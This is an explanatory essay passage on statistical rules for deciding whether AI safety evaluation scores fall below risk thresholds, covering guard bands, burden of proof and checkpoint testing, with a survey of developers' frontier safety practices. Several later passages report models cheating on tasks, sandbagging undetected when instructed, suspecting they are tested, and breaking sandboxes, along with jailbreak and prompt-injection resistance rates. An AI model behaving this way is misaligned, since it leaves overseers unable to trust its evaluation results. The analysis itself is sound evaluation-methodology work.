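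*Finite-Sample Decision Instability in Threshold-Based Process Capability Approval* (Jiang and Yang, 2026) proves the same result for factories. Many manufacturers approve a production process when its estimated capability, a measure of how comfortably its output stays within specification, reaches a fixed number such as 1.33. If the process's true capability is exactly that number, the chance of approval tends to 50% as the sample grows.

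More data narrows the range of true scores for which the verdict is unreliable. In Jiang and Yang's setting, quadrupling the sample halves this range. In the invented example, a plain comparison is wrong at least a fifth of the time for true scores between 0.468 and 0.532. With three graders, even unlimited items would narrow that range only to between 0.475 and 0.525.

Measurement specialists call this rule simple acceptance or shared risk, because the producer and the user share the consequences of wrong decisions. According to OIML, they usually also require the uncertainty to be small. One rule for measuring instruments requires the expanded uncertainty, which is twice the standard error, to be at most a third of the largest permitted error. The invented evaluation would meet a similar condition, because its expanded uncertainty of 0.076 is less than a sixth of the permitted range from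 0 to 0.50. Even so, a model whose true score is exactly at the threshold would pass half the time.

### Guard bands

To reduce that chance to 5%, the assessor solves $\Phi((A-0.50)/0.038) = 0.05$, which gives

$$A = 0.50 - 1.645 \times 0.038 = 0.437$$

The guard band is the gap of 0.063 between this limit and the threshold. The observed 0.44 falls just inside the band, so the verdict is not "below". This rule always gives the same verdict as the upper-bound rule, because an average is more than 1.645 standard errors below the threshold exactly when its upper bound is below the threshold.

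The table compares guard bands of different widths. The last two columns give the chance of a "below" verdict for models with true scores of 0.50 and 0.40.

| Width of guard band | Acceptance limit | Verdict for 0.44 | True score 0.50 | True score 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.500 | Below | 50% | over 99% |
| 1.645 standard errors | 0.437 | Not below | 5% | 84% |
| 2 standard errors | 0.424 | Not below | 2.3% | 73% |
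| 3 standard errors | 0.386 | Not below | 0.1% | 35% |

OIML calls the chance of accepting a bad item the consumer's risk and the chance of rejecting a good one the producer's risk. In a safety evaluation, the consumer's risk falls mainly on the public and the producer's risk falls on the developer. *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019), from ILAC, the international association for laboratory accreditation, repeats OIML's warning that under a two-outcome rule, lowering one risk always raises the other. With the widest guard band in the table, a model at the threshold almost never passes, but a model ten points below the threshold fails nearly two thirds of its evaluations.

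ILAC leaves the choice of rule to the customer who receives the result, on the grounds that this customer takes the risk. This works for a factory that sends its gauges to a laboratory, but less well for an AI developer, because a developer that chooses the rule for its own model also chooses how much risk other people take.

ILAC also expects the parties to agree on the rule before anyone takes a measurement, because the same result can pass with one guard band and fail with a wider one. In the invented example, an assessor who saw the 0.44 first could decide that a 10% risk was acceptable, which would move the limit to 0.451 and change the verdict. Established standards have no single guard band width. OIML's 2012 guide describes a default of two standard errors in ISO 14253-1, a standard for checking manufactured parts, while ILAC lists about 1.66 standard errors for the 2017 edition.

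When the standard error comes from few measurements, the guard band should be wider. In one of OIML's examples, a laboratory checks its test for the steroid nandrolone on ten samples and multiplies the resulting standard deviation by 1.83, the factor from a t distribution with nine degrees of freedom. In the invented evaluation, Satterthwaite's factor of 2.05 gives a limit of 0.422.

An assessor can recalculate the guard band for each evaluation or fix it in advance. Recalculating gives a more precise evaluation a smaller guard band. With 100 items, one run and nine graders, the limit would be 0.447 and an average of 0.44 would pass. But two assessors could obtain the same average for the same model and reach opposite verdicts. The World Anti-Doping Agency avoids this by basing its guard band on the largest uncertainty it accepts, so every laboratory uses the same one.

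A fixed guard band also protects against chance agreement between graders. In the earlier case where such agreement lowered the standard error to 0.027, a score of 0.44 would pass under a recalculated limit but not under a fixed guard band of 0.063. However, the developer would have to base the fixed width on earlier evaluations, whose variance components may not apply to the new model.

### The probability that the model is below the threshold

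A guard band controls how often the rule is wrong about a model at the threshold. A decision-maker may prefer to know how likely it is that this particular model is below the threshold, which OIML calls the conformance probability. With a flat prior, which treats all true scores as equally plausible before the evaluation, it is

$$p_c = \Phi\left(\frac{0.50-0.44}{0.038}\right) = 0.942$$

Treating the three graders as fixed gives a standard error of 0.024 and a probability of 0.995. Under a flat prior, requiring a probability of at least 0.95 is the same rule as the 5% guard band, and the example narrowly fails it with a probability of 0.942. Using a t distribution with 4.6 degrees of freedom lowers the 0.942 to about 0.91.

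As with pooling, the choice of prior can change the verdict. If the prior comes from earlier models whose true scores averaged 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.08, the probability that the true score is below the threshold is 0.994, which meets a 95% requirement. If the developer instead expects a score around 0.60, with the same standard deviation, the probability is only 0.81, too low to meet it.

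OIML distinguishes the specific risk of accepting one measured item from the global risk, which is an average over everything a process produces. One of ILAC's sample rules allows a global risk of up to 2%. But a low global risk may only mean that dangerous models are rare. Suppose that a developer's models follow the first of those priors, so that only about 0.6% of them have true scores above 0.50. Plain comparison would wrongly pass about 0.2% of all models, which is well within the 2% limit, but it would pass 29% of the models above the threshold. The 5% guard band would pass about 2% of those models.

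### The dependability index for a cut score

Robert Brennan and Michael Kane's dependability index also describes a population. They proposed it in the 1970s for mastery tests, which decide whether each student has reached a cut score. With $\lambda$ for the cut score, $\mu_{\text{pop}}$ for the average true score of the models, $\sigma^2_{\text{model}}$ for the variance of their true scores and $\sigma^2_\Delta$ for the absolute error variance, it is

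$$\Phi(\lambda) = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{model}} + (\mu_{\text{pop}}-\lambda)^2}{\sigma^2_{\text{model}} + (\mu_{\text{pop}}-\lambda)^2 + \sigma^2_\Delta}$$

Here $\Phi$ denotes the index, not the normal distribution function. The numerator is the average squared distance of true scores from the cut score, and the denominator is the same quantity for observed scores. For models that average 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.08, the index at a cut score of 0.50 is 0.0464/0.0479, or 0.97. The ordinary dependability coefficient, which omits the distance from the cut score, is 0.81.

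The index also takes into account that classification is easier when most scores are far from the threshold. If the models averaged 0.48 instead of 0.30, the same evaluation would have an index of 0.82. A developer could use the index to decide whether an evaluation is precise enough for a whole series of models.

The index is little help in judging any one model. Even if every earlier model had a true score of exactly 0.30, leaving no real differences for the evaluation to detect, the index would be 0.96. *Coefficients and Indices in G Theory* (Brennan, 2021) covers signal–noise ratios along with dependability coefficients, and the ratios show the contrast more clearly. For the population that averages 0.30, the average squared distance from the threshold is 32 times the error variance, but for the tested model, the squared distance between 0.44 and 0.50 is only 2.5 times the error variance.

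### Who has to prove what

In what OIML calls guarded rejection, the guard band lies on the other side of the limit. In OIML's example, police enforce a speed limit of 100 km/h with a radar that has a relative standard uncertainty of 2%. To be 99.9% sure that a driver broke the limit, they issue tickets only at measured speeds of about 107 km/h or more.

In the invented evaluation, guarded rejection with a 5% risk would treat the model as above the threshold only if its average exceeded 0.563. The interval within 1.645 standard errors of the average runs from 0.377 to 0.503. Because this interval contains the threshold of 0.50, the evaluation has not shown whether the model is above or below it. The model therefore gets safeguards if the developer omits them only once a model is shown to be below the threshold, but not if the developer adds them only once a model is shown to be above it.

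This choice matters more than the width of the guard band. Under the first policy, a model with a true score of 0.56 would go without safeguards in just over half of evaluations. The policy also rewards imprecise evaluations, because a larger standard error makes it harder to show that a score is above the threshold. With three graders, a model with a true score of 0.58 would go without safeguards 33% of the time. With one grader and the same variance components, the standard error would be 0.058 and the figure would rise to 60%.

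Requiring proof that a score is below the threshold reverses this incentive, because a developer with a safe model then has a reason to pay for more graders. The police have good reason to accept the opposite burden of proof, since a wrong ticket punishes an innocent driver, whereas an unnecessary safeguard mainly costs a developer money and causes users some inconvenience.

### Three-way verdicts

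The assessor can instead report "undecided" when the interval contains the threshold. Sokolov, Giudici and Kolesnikov (2026) propose this in *Confidence regions for SAFE AI compliance scores*, for scores that combine accuracy, explainability and robustness. Higher scores are better on their scale, so a system passes if its whole interval is above the threshold and fails if the whole interval is below it.

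Sokolov and colleagues give the example of a simulated AI agent that is checked before and after it acts. The combined score is 0.808, with a 95% interval from 0.768 to 0.847. At a threshold of 0.75 the action goes ahead, while at 0.80 the decision is escalated. They also calculate the interval as if errors in the two checks were independent, which narrows it to between 0.773 and 0.843. With that interval, a threshold of 0.77 would give a pass instead of an escalation.

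ILAC describes a version with four outcomes: pass, conditional pass, conditional fail and fail. With a guard band of two standard errors, the invented model would receive a conditional pass, because its average lies between 0.424 and 0.50. This label is risky for a safety decision because ILAC puts the chance of a false acceptance at up to 50% for a conditional pass close to the limit, and a hurried reader may notice only the word "pass".

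A single "undecided" category hides how likely the true score is to be below the threshold. With 5% limits on both sides, averages of 0.44 and 0.55 are both undecided, but under a flat prior the probability that the true score is below the threshold is 0.94 for the first and 0.10 for the second. An assessor who reports "undecided" should therefore also report this probability.

Somebody must still decide what to do after an inconclusive result. *Statistical methods guidelines for the evaluation of conformity with specified requirements*, from the British standards body BSI, explicitly gives no rules for this. A three-way verdict makes a difference only if escalation brings in new evidence, such as expert grading of the disputed responses. If escalation always ends with the model's release under ordinary safeguards, the policy is the same as guarded rejection, and if it always ends with stricter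 safeguards, the policy is the same as requiring proof that the model is below.

Repeating the evaluation and using only the new result is a poor form of escalation. A model exactly at the threshold might have a 5% chance of "below", a 5% chance of "above" and a 90% chance of "undecided". If the developer repeats each undecided evaluation once, with new items and graders, the chance of ending with "below" rises to 9.5%. If the developer keeps repeating it until a result is decisive, the chance rises to 50%, the same as when the score is simply compared with the threshold. A sequential test that combines all the scores avoids this increase.

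### Power and the distance to the threshold

The power of an evaluation is the chance that it will show a safe model to be below the threshold. With the 5% guard band it is

$$\text{Power} = \Phi\left(\frac{0.50-\mu}{\mathrm{SE}} - 1.645\right)$$

Power therefore depends on the distance to the threshold, measured in standard errors. The table compares the original design with a larger one. The larger design uses 200 items, one run and 12 graders, and has a standard error of 0.024.

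| True score | 100 items, 3 runs, 3 graders | 200 items, 1 run, 12 graders |
|---|---|---|
| 0.48 | 13% | 21% |
| 0.46 | 28% | 50% |
| 0.44 | 47% | 80% |
| 0.42 | 67% | 95% |
| 0.40 | 84% | 99% |

To have an 80% chance of a "below" verdict (a power of 80%), a model's true score must be about 2.5 standard errors below the threshold. For the original design, that means a true score of about 0.405. A model with a true score of 0.44 would fail to get a "below" verdict more often than not, so the failure in the example is weak evidence that the model is dangerous. With three graders, such a model would have only a 64% chance of a "below" verdict even if the number of items were unlimited.

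A developer can make this calculation before the evaluation. If it expects a true score near 0.44, the original design is hardly worth running, because the two decisions are almost equally likely. The larger design requires 2,400 scores instead of 900. For a model expected to score 0.30, even the original design is larger than necessary.

### Testing many checkpoints

Developers often test several checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at different stages of training. Suppose that ten checkpoints all have true scores of exactly 0.50, and that each gets its own items and graders. With the 5% guard band, the chance that at least one passes is

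$$1 - 0.95^{10} = 0.40$$

The lowest of the ten averages would typically be about 0.44. So if the developer picked the checkpoint because it had the lowest score, an observed 0.44 is much weaker evidence that the checkpoint's true score is below the threshold.

In practice, the developer would probably reuse the same items and graders. If the checkpoints also respond to them in much the same way, most of the error is common to all ten evaluations, and only the run and residual errors are new each time. The chance that at least one checkpoint passes is then about 11%, which is better than 40%. But because most of the error is shared, an unusually severe panel of graders may cause nearly all the checkpoints to pass, and their agreement will look like stronger evidence than it is.

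One remedy is to divide the 5% risk by the number of checkpoints. With ten checkpoints, each is tested at a 0.5% risk, which gives an acceptance limit of 0.402. This keeps the overall chance of a wrong "below" at 5% or less, however the errors are correlated, but it lowers the power for a checkpoint with a true score of 0.40 from 84% to about 52%. It is usually better to choose the checkpoint with one evaluation and test it with another that uses new items and graders. The second evaluation then has full power at the ordinary 5% risk.

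Requiring every checkpoint to pass increases the opposite error. A model whose true score stays at 0.40 throughout training passes each independent evaluation 84% of the time, but passes ten in a row only about 17% of the time. A developer that triggers stricter safeguards after a single failure should expect many false alarms.

A verdict on one checkpoint also may not apply to a version trained later. In *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift*, Platte, Thomanek and colleagues (2026) repeatedly trained identical systems for locating smartphones in mines. One configuration clearly passed a test based on its average performance, but its 5% quantile, the level that 95% of the trained versions should exceed, was less than a tenth of what guessing would achieve. Platte and colleagues therefore base deployment decisions on that quantile. A developer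 that retrains a model after the evaluation faces the same problem and should test the version it will release.

### The cost of each error

The choice between these rules depends on how bad each kind of error is. Let $\pi$ be the probability that the model is not below the threshold, $c_{FA}$ the cost of wrongly declaring it below, and $c_{FR}$ the cost of wrongly refusing to. Declaring it below has an expected cost of $\pi c_{FA}$, and refusing has an expected cost of $(1-\pi)c_{FR}$. The first is no larger than the second when

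$$\pi \le \frac{c_{FR}}{c_{FA}+c_{FR}}$$

*A Hybrid Statistical Learning Framework for Capability-Based Decision Support in Manufacturing* (Jiang and Yang, 2026) gives this rule for approving factory processes and describes ordinary thresholds and guard bands as implicit approximations to it. Plain comparison is the right rule if the two errors are equally bad. A 5% guard band is right if a false "below" is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, and a guard band of two standard errors is right if it is about 43 times as bad.

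In the invented example, $\pi$ is 0.058 under a flat prior, so declaring the model below the threshold is reasonable if a false "below" is less than about 16 times as bad as a false alarm. This limit falls to about 10 times after allowing for the few degrees of freedom, and rises to about 180 times if the three graders are fixed. For most plausible views of how bad the two errors are, whether the graders are treated as a sample therefore affects the verdict more than whether the guard band is 5% or 2.3%.

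The formula treats every false "below" as equally harmful, which is a simplification. If the true score of the model in the example is above the threshold, it is probably only slightly above, by about 0.016 on average. An error that small matters little if the danger rises gradually with the score, but a great deal if 0.50 is the point at which the model becomes useful to an attacker.

If a false "below" were 1,000 times as harmful as a false alarm, the assessor would require a probability of at least 99.9% that the model is below the threshold. The acceptance limit would be 0.382 with the normal distribution and about 0.26 with the t distribution for three graders. A developer in this position would gain more by hiring additional graders than by negotiating over the guard band.

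## How thresholds are applied in practice, and whether sampling error is the main doubt

An assessor can set an acceptance limit only if the threshold is on the same scale as the score, and many published thresholds are not on any scale. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed twelve AI developers' written policies for managing catastrophic risks. Every developer earned less than 25% of the available marks for defining how much risk is acceptable. Thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" without any measurable condition. The grades were for written commitments, so developers may be more precise internally.

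### Thresholds in words and margins without numbers

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) collects the wording of developers' thresholds for hacking. OpenAI's Critical level, for instance, applies if a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. Few of these thresholds include numbers, though one from the developer Magic includes a tenfold fall in an expert attacker's costs. Jackson and colleagues argue that thresholds should be quantitative and account for uncertainty, so that developers know when they are getting close.

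OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra meets the Critical threshold. It also gives 95% intervals for how often the model resisted a fixed set of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around its refusals. Those intervals describe a safeguard and cannot help decide whether Astra meets the Critical threshold, because the threshold contains no number to compare them with. OpenAI tightened its internal controls once it judged that Astra might reach the threshold, without waiting for proof.

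Google DeepMind comes closer to a numerical rule. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes defining the capability at which misuse could occur and mapping it to a measurable score on a set of tests. The company's Frontier Safety Framework adds a safety buffer, so an early-warning test should raise an alert before a model reaches the critical level. The buffer mainly allows for how much a model may improve before the next round of tests. It has the same form as a guard band but a different purpose, and a buffer sized for expected progress may be too small if the score is also imprecise.

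The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025), which developers can sign to demonstrate compliance with the EU's AI Act, calls for the broadest safety margin. Signatories define measurable risk tiers themselves and must include the margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must account for capabilities that the tests failed to bring out, later improvements to the model, and safeguards that attackers get around. The Code does not specify the margin's size or require a confidence interval.

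### What Anthropic did with its numerical marks

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 includes several numerical thresholds. On two long tasks about acquiring a pathogen, Anthropic considers a score above 0.80 notable, and the model scored 0.81 and 0.87. Anthropic discusses these scores without giving an interval. If the standard error were as large as the 0.038 in the invented example, the range within 1.645 standard errors of 0.81 would run from about 0.75 to 0.87. That range includes 0.80, so the first result would be undecided.

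A score of 0.79 would probably have led to the same decision, because Anthropic already treats its recent models as able to help people with basic technical training make known weapons, and applies matching safeguards. In effect, the company assumes a model is above the threshold unless the evidence shows otherwise.

On a multiple-choice virology test, the threshold was the experts' average score of 0.221, and the model scored 0.58. Anthropic does report a 95% interval here, calculated by resampling trials, but sampling error could not plausibly account for a gap of 36 percentage points.

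An interval may account for little of the uncertainty in a comparison with a threshold. A third evaluation compared eight attempts at one RNA sequence design task with the results of 57 people, using the 75th percentile of the human scores as the threshold. The eight attempts can be used to estimate variation between runs, but not variation between items, because there was only one task. The threshold is also uncertain. If the 57 people represent a wider group of specialists, that group's 75th percentile could lie anywhere between roughly the 64th and 86th percentiles of the sample.

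Anthropic's most important conclusion was that the model cannot replace the few world-leading specialists needed to develop new weapons. Anthropic based this on weaknesses that expert testers observed, such as a lack of original ideas and poor strategic judgment. It considers the automated tests necessary but not sufficient for this decision.

The company also has a numerical threshold for AI research, a sustained doubling of the pace of progress caused by AI. It reports no such doubling but withholds many of the measurements as sensitive. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reached the same conclusion three weeks later. According to the blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the evaluation organisation METR later estimated an acceleration inside Anthropic of about 1.9 times, and potentially up to 3. The estimate of 1.9 is below the threshold of 2, but a rule based on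 the upper figure would not put the acceleration below it. thezvi disputes Anthropic's decision that its next model, Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the threshold. However, METR's estimate concerned a different internal model, and "up to 3" is not a stated confidence limit.

Developers can also stop relying on numerical marks once models pass them. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a critique of the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, describes a test in which one setup achieved a 427-fold speed-up, well above a mark of 300. The verdict that the model had not crossed the autonomy threshold then rested mainly on impressions and a survey of 16 employees. Even if 16 randomly chosen employees all agreed, up to 17% of their colleagues could disagree under the exact bound. Anthropic did not run its older automated research tasks on Mythos 5.1 because recent models had passed the best human results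 on many of them.

### Numbers that decide on their own

AILuminate assigns grades directly from the measured rate of harmful responses. The top grade requires a rate below 0.1%. The boundaries between the other four grades are half, one and a half, and three times the reference system's rate. On a test of 12,000 prompts, a system with 11 harmful responses would earn the top grade. If the prompts were independent and the grading perfect, a system whose true rate was exactly 0.1% would earn it 46% of the time. For the exact upper confidence bound to fall below 0.1%, a system could give at most six harmful responses.

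Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) give the plainest example of a verdict without an uncertainty estimate in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. Their illustration of statistical reasoning is a system with an estimated risk score of 0.18 and a threshold of 0.25, which they judge acceptable for deployment because the score is below the threshold.

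Whether that is right depends on the standard error, which the example omits. Under the upper-bound rule, the standard error would have to be below 0.043 for the system to pass. The invented evaluation's standard error of 0.038 would give an upper bound of 0.243, and the system would pass, but using Satterthwaite's factor for three graders would raise the bound to 0.258, and it would fail. If the score were the share of failures in independent trials, about 82 trials would make the standard error small enough.

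Lee and colleagues offer this as a short illustration, and elsewhere their template for threshold decisions does call for the analyst to carry uncertainty through to the combined result. In their case study, an AI system replaces one of two reviewers of government tenders. Over 200 synthetic cases, the two reviewers' inconsistency was 2.8% with the AI and 3.0% without it, against a limit of 5%. They report checking this with bootstrap tests and confidence intervals. However, 200 cases leave little margin for sampling error. If each case counted simply as consistent or inconsistent, five inconsistent cases would give a rate of 2.5% and an exact upper bound of 5.2%, which is above the limit.

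The table compares these practices.

| Threshold | Is it a number? | Interval or margin | What it covers | Does the verdict use it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, pathogen tasks | Yes, 0.80 | None stated with the scores | – | No |
| Anthropic, virology questions | Yes, 0.221 | 95% interval | Trials | No |
| Anthropic, new weapons | No | None for the overall verdict | – | No |
| Anthropic, pace of AI research | Yes, 2 times | None published | – | Not visibly |
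| OpenAI, Critical cyber level | No | 95% intervals on jailbreak tests | Not specified | No |
| Google DeepMind, critical levels | Mapped to test scores | Safety buffer | Mainly progress between tests | Yes, through an earlier alert |
| EU Code of Practice | Developers define measurable tiers | Safety margin of unspecified size | Missed capability, later progress, failed safeguards | Yes |
| AILuminate, grades | Yes, a rate or ratio | None in the grade boundaries | – | No |

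### The case that other errors are larger

Sampling error may be the smallest problem with an evaluation score, which gives developers a serious defence for leaving out a confidence interval. METR's June 2026 result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is the best example. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR can count a run in which the model cheats as a failure, count it as a success or exclude it. Depending on how METR scored cheating, the horizon was 11.3 hours, about 71 hours or more than 270 hours.

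The 11.3-hour estimate had an interval of 5 to 40 hours, which contains neither of the other estimates. If a developer had set a threshold of 50 hours, the whole interval would be below it, so even a cautious statistical rule would classify the result as below the threshold. Either of the other scoring rules would put the estimate above it. The interval's upper limit is 3.5 times the estimate, while changing the scoring rule can raise the estimate about 24-fold. The two higher estimates should be treated with caution because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

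Rewriting a test can have a similar, smaller effect. When Anthropic updated its virology test, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Claude Mythos 5's rose from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their order. Some of this may be chance, but if the threshold had been 0.57, both models would have switched sides of it. An interval calculated from one version of the test does not account for differences between versions.

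The choice of quantity also matters. Anthropic surveyed its technical staff about an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, and they estimated on average that it made them about four times as productive. Anthropic estimated that this sped up overall progress by a factor of less than 2, and METR suspects that the staff overestimated their gains. A more precise survey would not have settled which figure to compare with a threshold of 2.

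### Capability that the tests do not bring out

Under-elicitation occurs when a test fails to bring out everything a model can do. In the invented example, suppose the threshold concerns ability and the model refused 12% of the items. If it could have done as well on those as on the rest, its score without refusals would have been 0.44/0.88, or 0.50, which is the threshold, so the refusals alone would account for its lower score.

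Developers try to prevent this by testing a "helpful-only" version, trained without the usual safeguards. Anthropic did so for Mythos 5.1, but that version still occasionally refused or underperformed on dangerous biology tasks. Anthropic also suspects that some of the weaknesses behind its new-weapons verdict were more pronounced in that version than in the released model. It found similar weaknesses in the released model and kept its verdict, with modestly less confidence.

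Time and effort limits have the same effect. Mythos 5.1 scored slightly below Opus 5 on a test of diagnosing real engineering problems, although Anthropic's staff found it somewhat more useful for such work. It may have scored lower because it ran shorter investigations on the same budget. Anthropic doubts that this changed the score much, and counts the score as evidence that the model is below the 85% expected of a full substitute for research staff.

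A model may also hold back deliberately. OpenAI found that Astra, when instructed to, could underperform in evaluations without detection, but this is not evidence that it did so in its own safety tests. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the latest Claude models said they suspected they were being tested, and did so more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. If suspicion changes a model's answers, every run and item may share the resulting error.

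### Tests that stand in for the danger

Even if a model makes its full effort on a test, its score may reveal little about the real danger. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of testing whether a model can discover security flaws. If the flaw appeared in the model's training data, the model may remember it, and if the model can search the internet, it may look the flaw up. Cutting off the internet prevents the search, but real attackers have internet access.

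Anthropic has similar doubts about a test in which models design DNA fragments that evade the screening used by gene-synthesis companies. Mythos 5.1 met all five criteria for only one of ten pathogens, and the mark for even "low concern" is all ten. But the automatic grading may reject designs that would work and accept others that would not. Anthropic plans to stop using the test because it increasingly doubts that the results show whether a design is biologically viable.

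An average score can also understate what a persistent attacker would achieve. OpenAI reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of attempts to hijack it through malicious instructions hidden in outside content. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 100 would have a 19% chance of succeeding at least once. Shah and colleagues note that real attackers may put in much more effort than a developer's testers.

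### Why sampling error still has to count

These objections show that a confidence interval is not enough, but it is still needed. Even with the scoring rule fixed, METR's interval runs from 5 to 40 hours, so a threshold of 20 hours would leave the verdict undecided.

The two kinds of error also combine. Suppose a model in the invented evaluation is exactly at the 0.50 threshold, but weak elicitation lowers its expected score to 0.47. A plain comparison would wrongly declare it below the threshold 78% of the time. The 5% guard band, which makes no allowance for elicitation, would do so about 20% of the time, four times the intended risk. A very large evaluation with no margin for elicitation would be wrong every time, because it would measure the lowered score precisely.

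Sampling error can also be large, especially when people make the judgments. Three chemistry experts rated how much Mythos 5.1 helped them, on a scale from 0 to 4. Two considered it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, a score of 3, and the third gave it 0. The average is 2 with a standard error of 1, so with two degrees of freedom the upper bound is beyond the top of the scale. Each expert developed a scenario with the model, so differences between experts cannot be separated from differences between scenarios. Anthropic emphasises that no expert has yet given a model a 4, but when none of three randomly chosen chemists gives a 4, the exact upper bound on the share of similar chemists who would give one is 63%.

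Developers can also apply qualitative doubts selectively. On a test of running covert influence campaigns, the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored in the range associated with Anthropic's higher risk tier. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test used simulated people as targets and appeared so easy that it could not distinguish between strong models. Both are good reasons for doubt, but the same kind of doubt applies to reassuring scores on artificial tests. A developer that discounts only the alarming scores will too often conclude that a model is below the threshold. Fixing the size of the margin in advance makes this selective discounting harder.

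### A margin for each kind of error

An assessor can estimate the effect of weak elicitation by giving the model better tools, more time or more attempts on some of the items. Let $b$ be the average gain in score and $\mathrm{SE}_b$ its standard error. If the errors are independent and $T$ is the threshold, the acceptance limit becomes

$$A = T - b - 1.645\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}^2 + \mathrm{SE}_b^2}$$

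The assessor subtracts the full gain because it is a systematic error in a known direction, which does not average out. The assessor estimated the gain from a sample of items, so correcting for it adds sampling error, and the gain's standard error is therefore included under the square root.

Suppose better elicitation on 50 items of the invented evaluation raises the score by 0.04 on average, and the gains have a standard deviation of 0.20. Then $\mathrm{SE}_b$ is 0.028. The table adds this margin and two others in turn, all with invented sizes.

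| Source of error | How to set the margin | Value in the example | Acceptance limit so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items, runs and graders | 1.645 standard errors | Standard error 0.038 | 0.437 |
| Under-elicitation | Measured gain and its uncertainty | 0.04, standard error 0.028 | 0.382 |
| Progress before the next test | Expected monthly rise times months | 0.02 × 3 = 0.06 | 0.322 |
| Test stands in for the danger | Lower the threshold itself | 0.05 | 0.272 |

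The last two rows rest on weaker evidence. The expected rise is a forecast from earlier models, and the assessor needs it only if the verdict has to cover later versions or improved tools. The 0.05 in the last row is an expert's guess unless a study has compared test scores with what people achieve with a model's help on realistic but harmless tasks.

With all the margins added together, a model with a true score of 0.30, the average of the earlier models in the invented example, would pass only about 23% of the time. A developer could reasonably decide to apply the safeguards without trying to prove the model is below the threshold, as Anthropic did for known weapons. It could also build some of the margin into the test. Shah and colleagues suggest giving the testers of safeguards advantages that attackers would lack, such as full knowledge of the defences. The measured score then includes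 an allowance for attackers' greater effort, although nobody knows exactly how large that allowance is.

No sensible margin covers a disagreement as large as the one over how to score cheating. A developer that allowed for all three of METR's estimates could declare GPT-5.6 Sol "below" only for thresholds above 270 hours. Gekker and colleagues recommend that experts agree on a threshold while designing the evaluation, and that they test both at that level and within a margin of it. The experts also need to agree in advance on how to score cheating, refusals and runs that exceed their time limit. The developer can still publish the score under the other scoring rules, so that readers can see whether the verdict depends on that choice.
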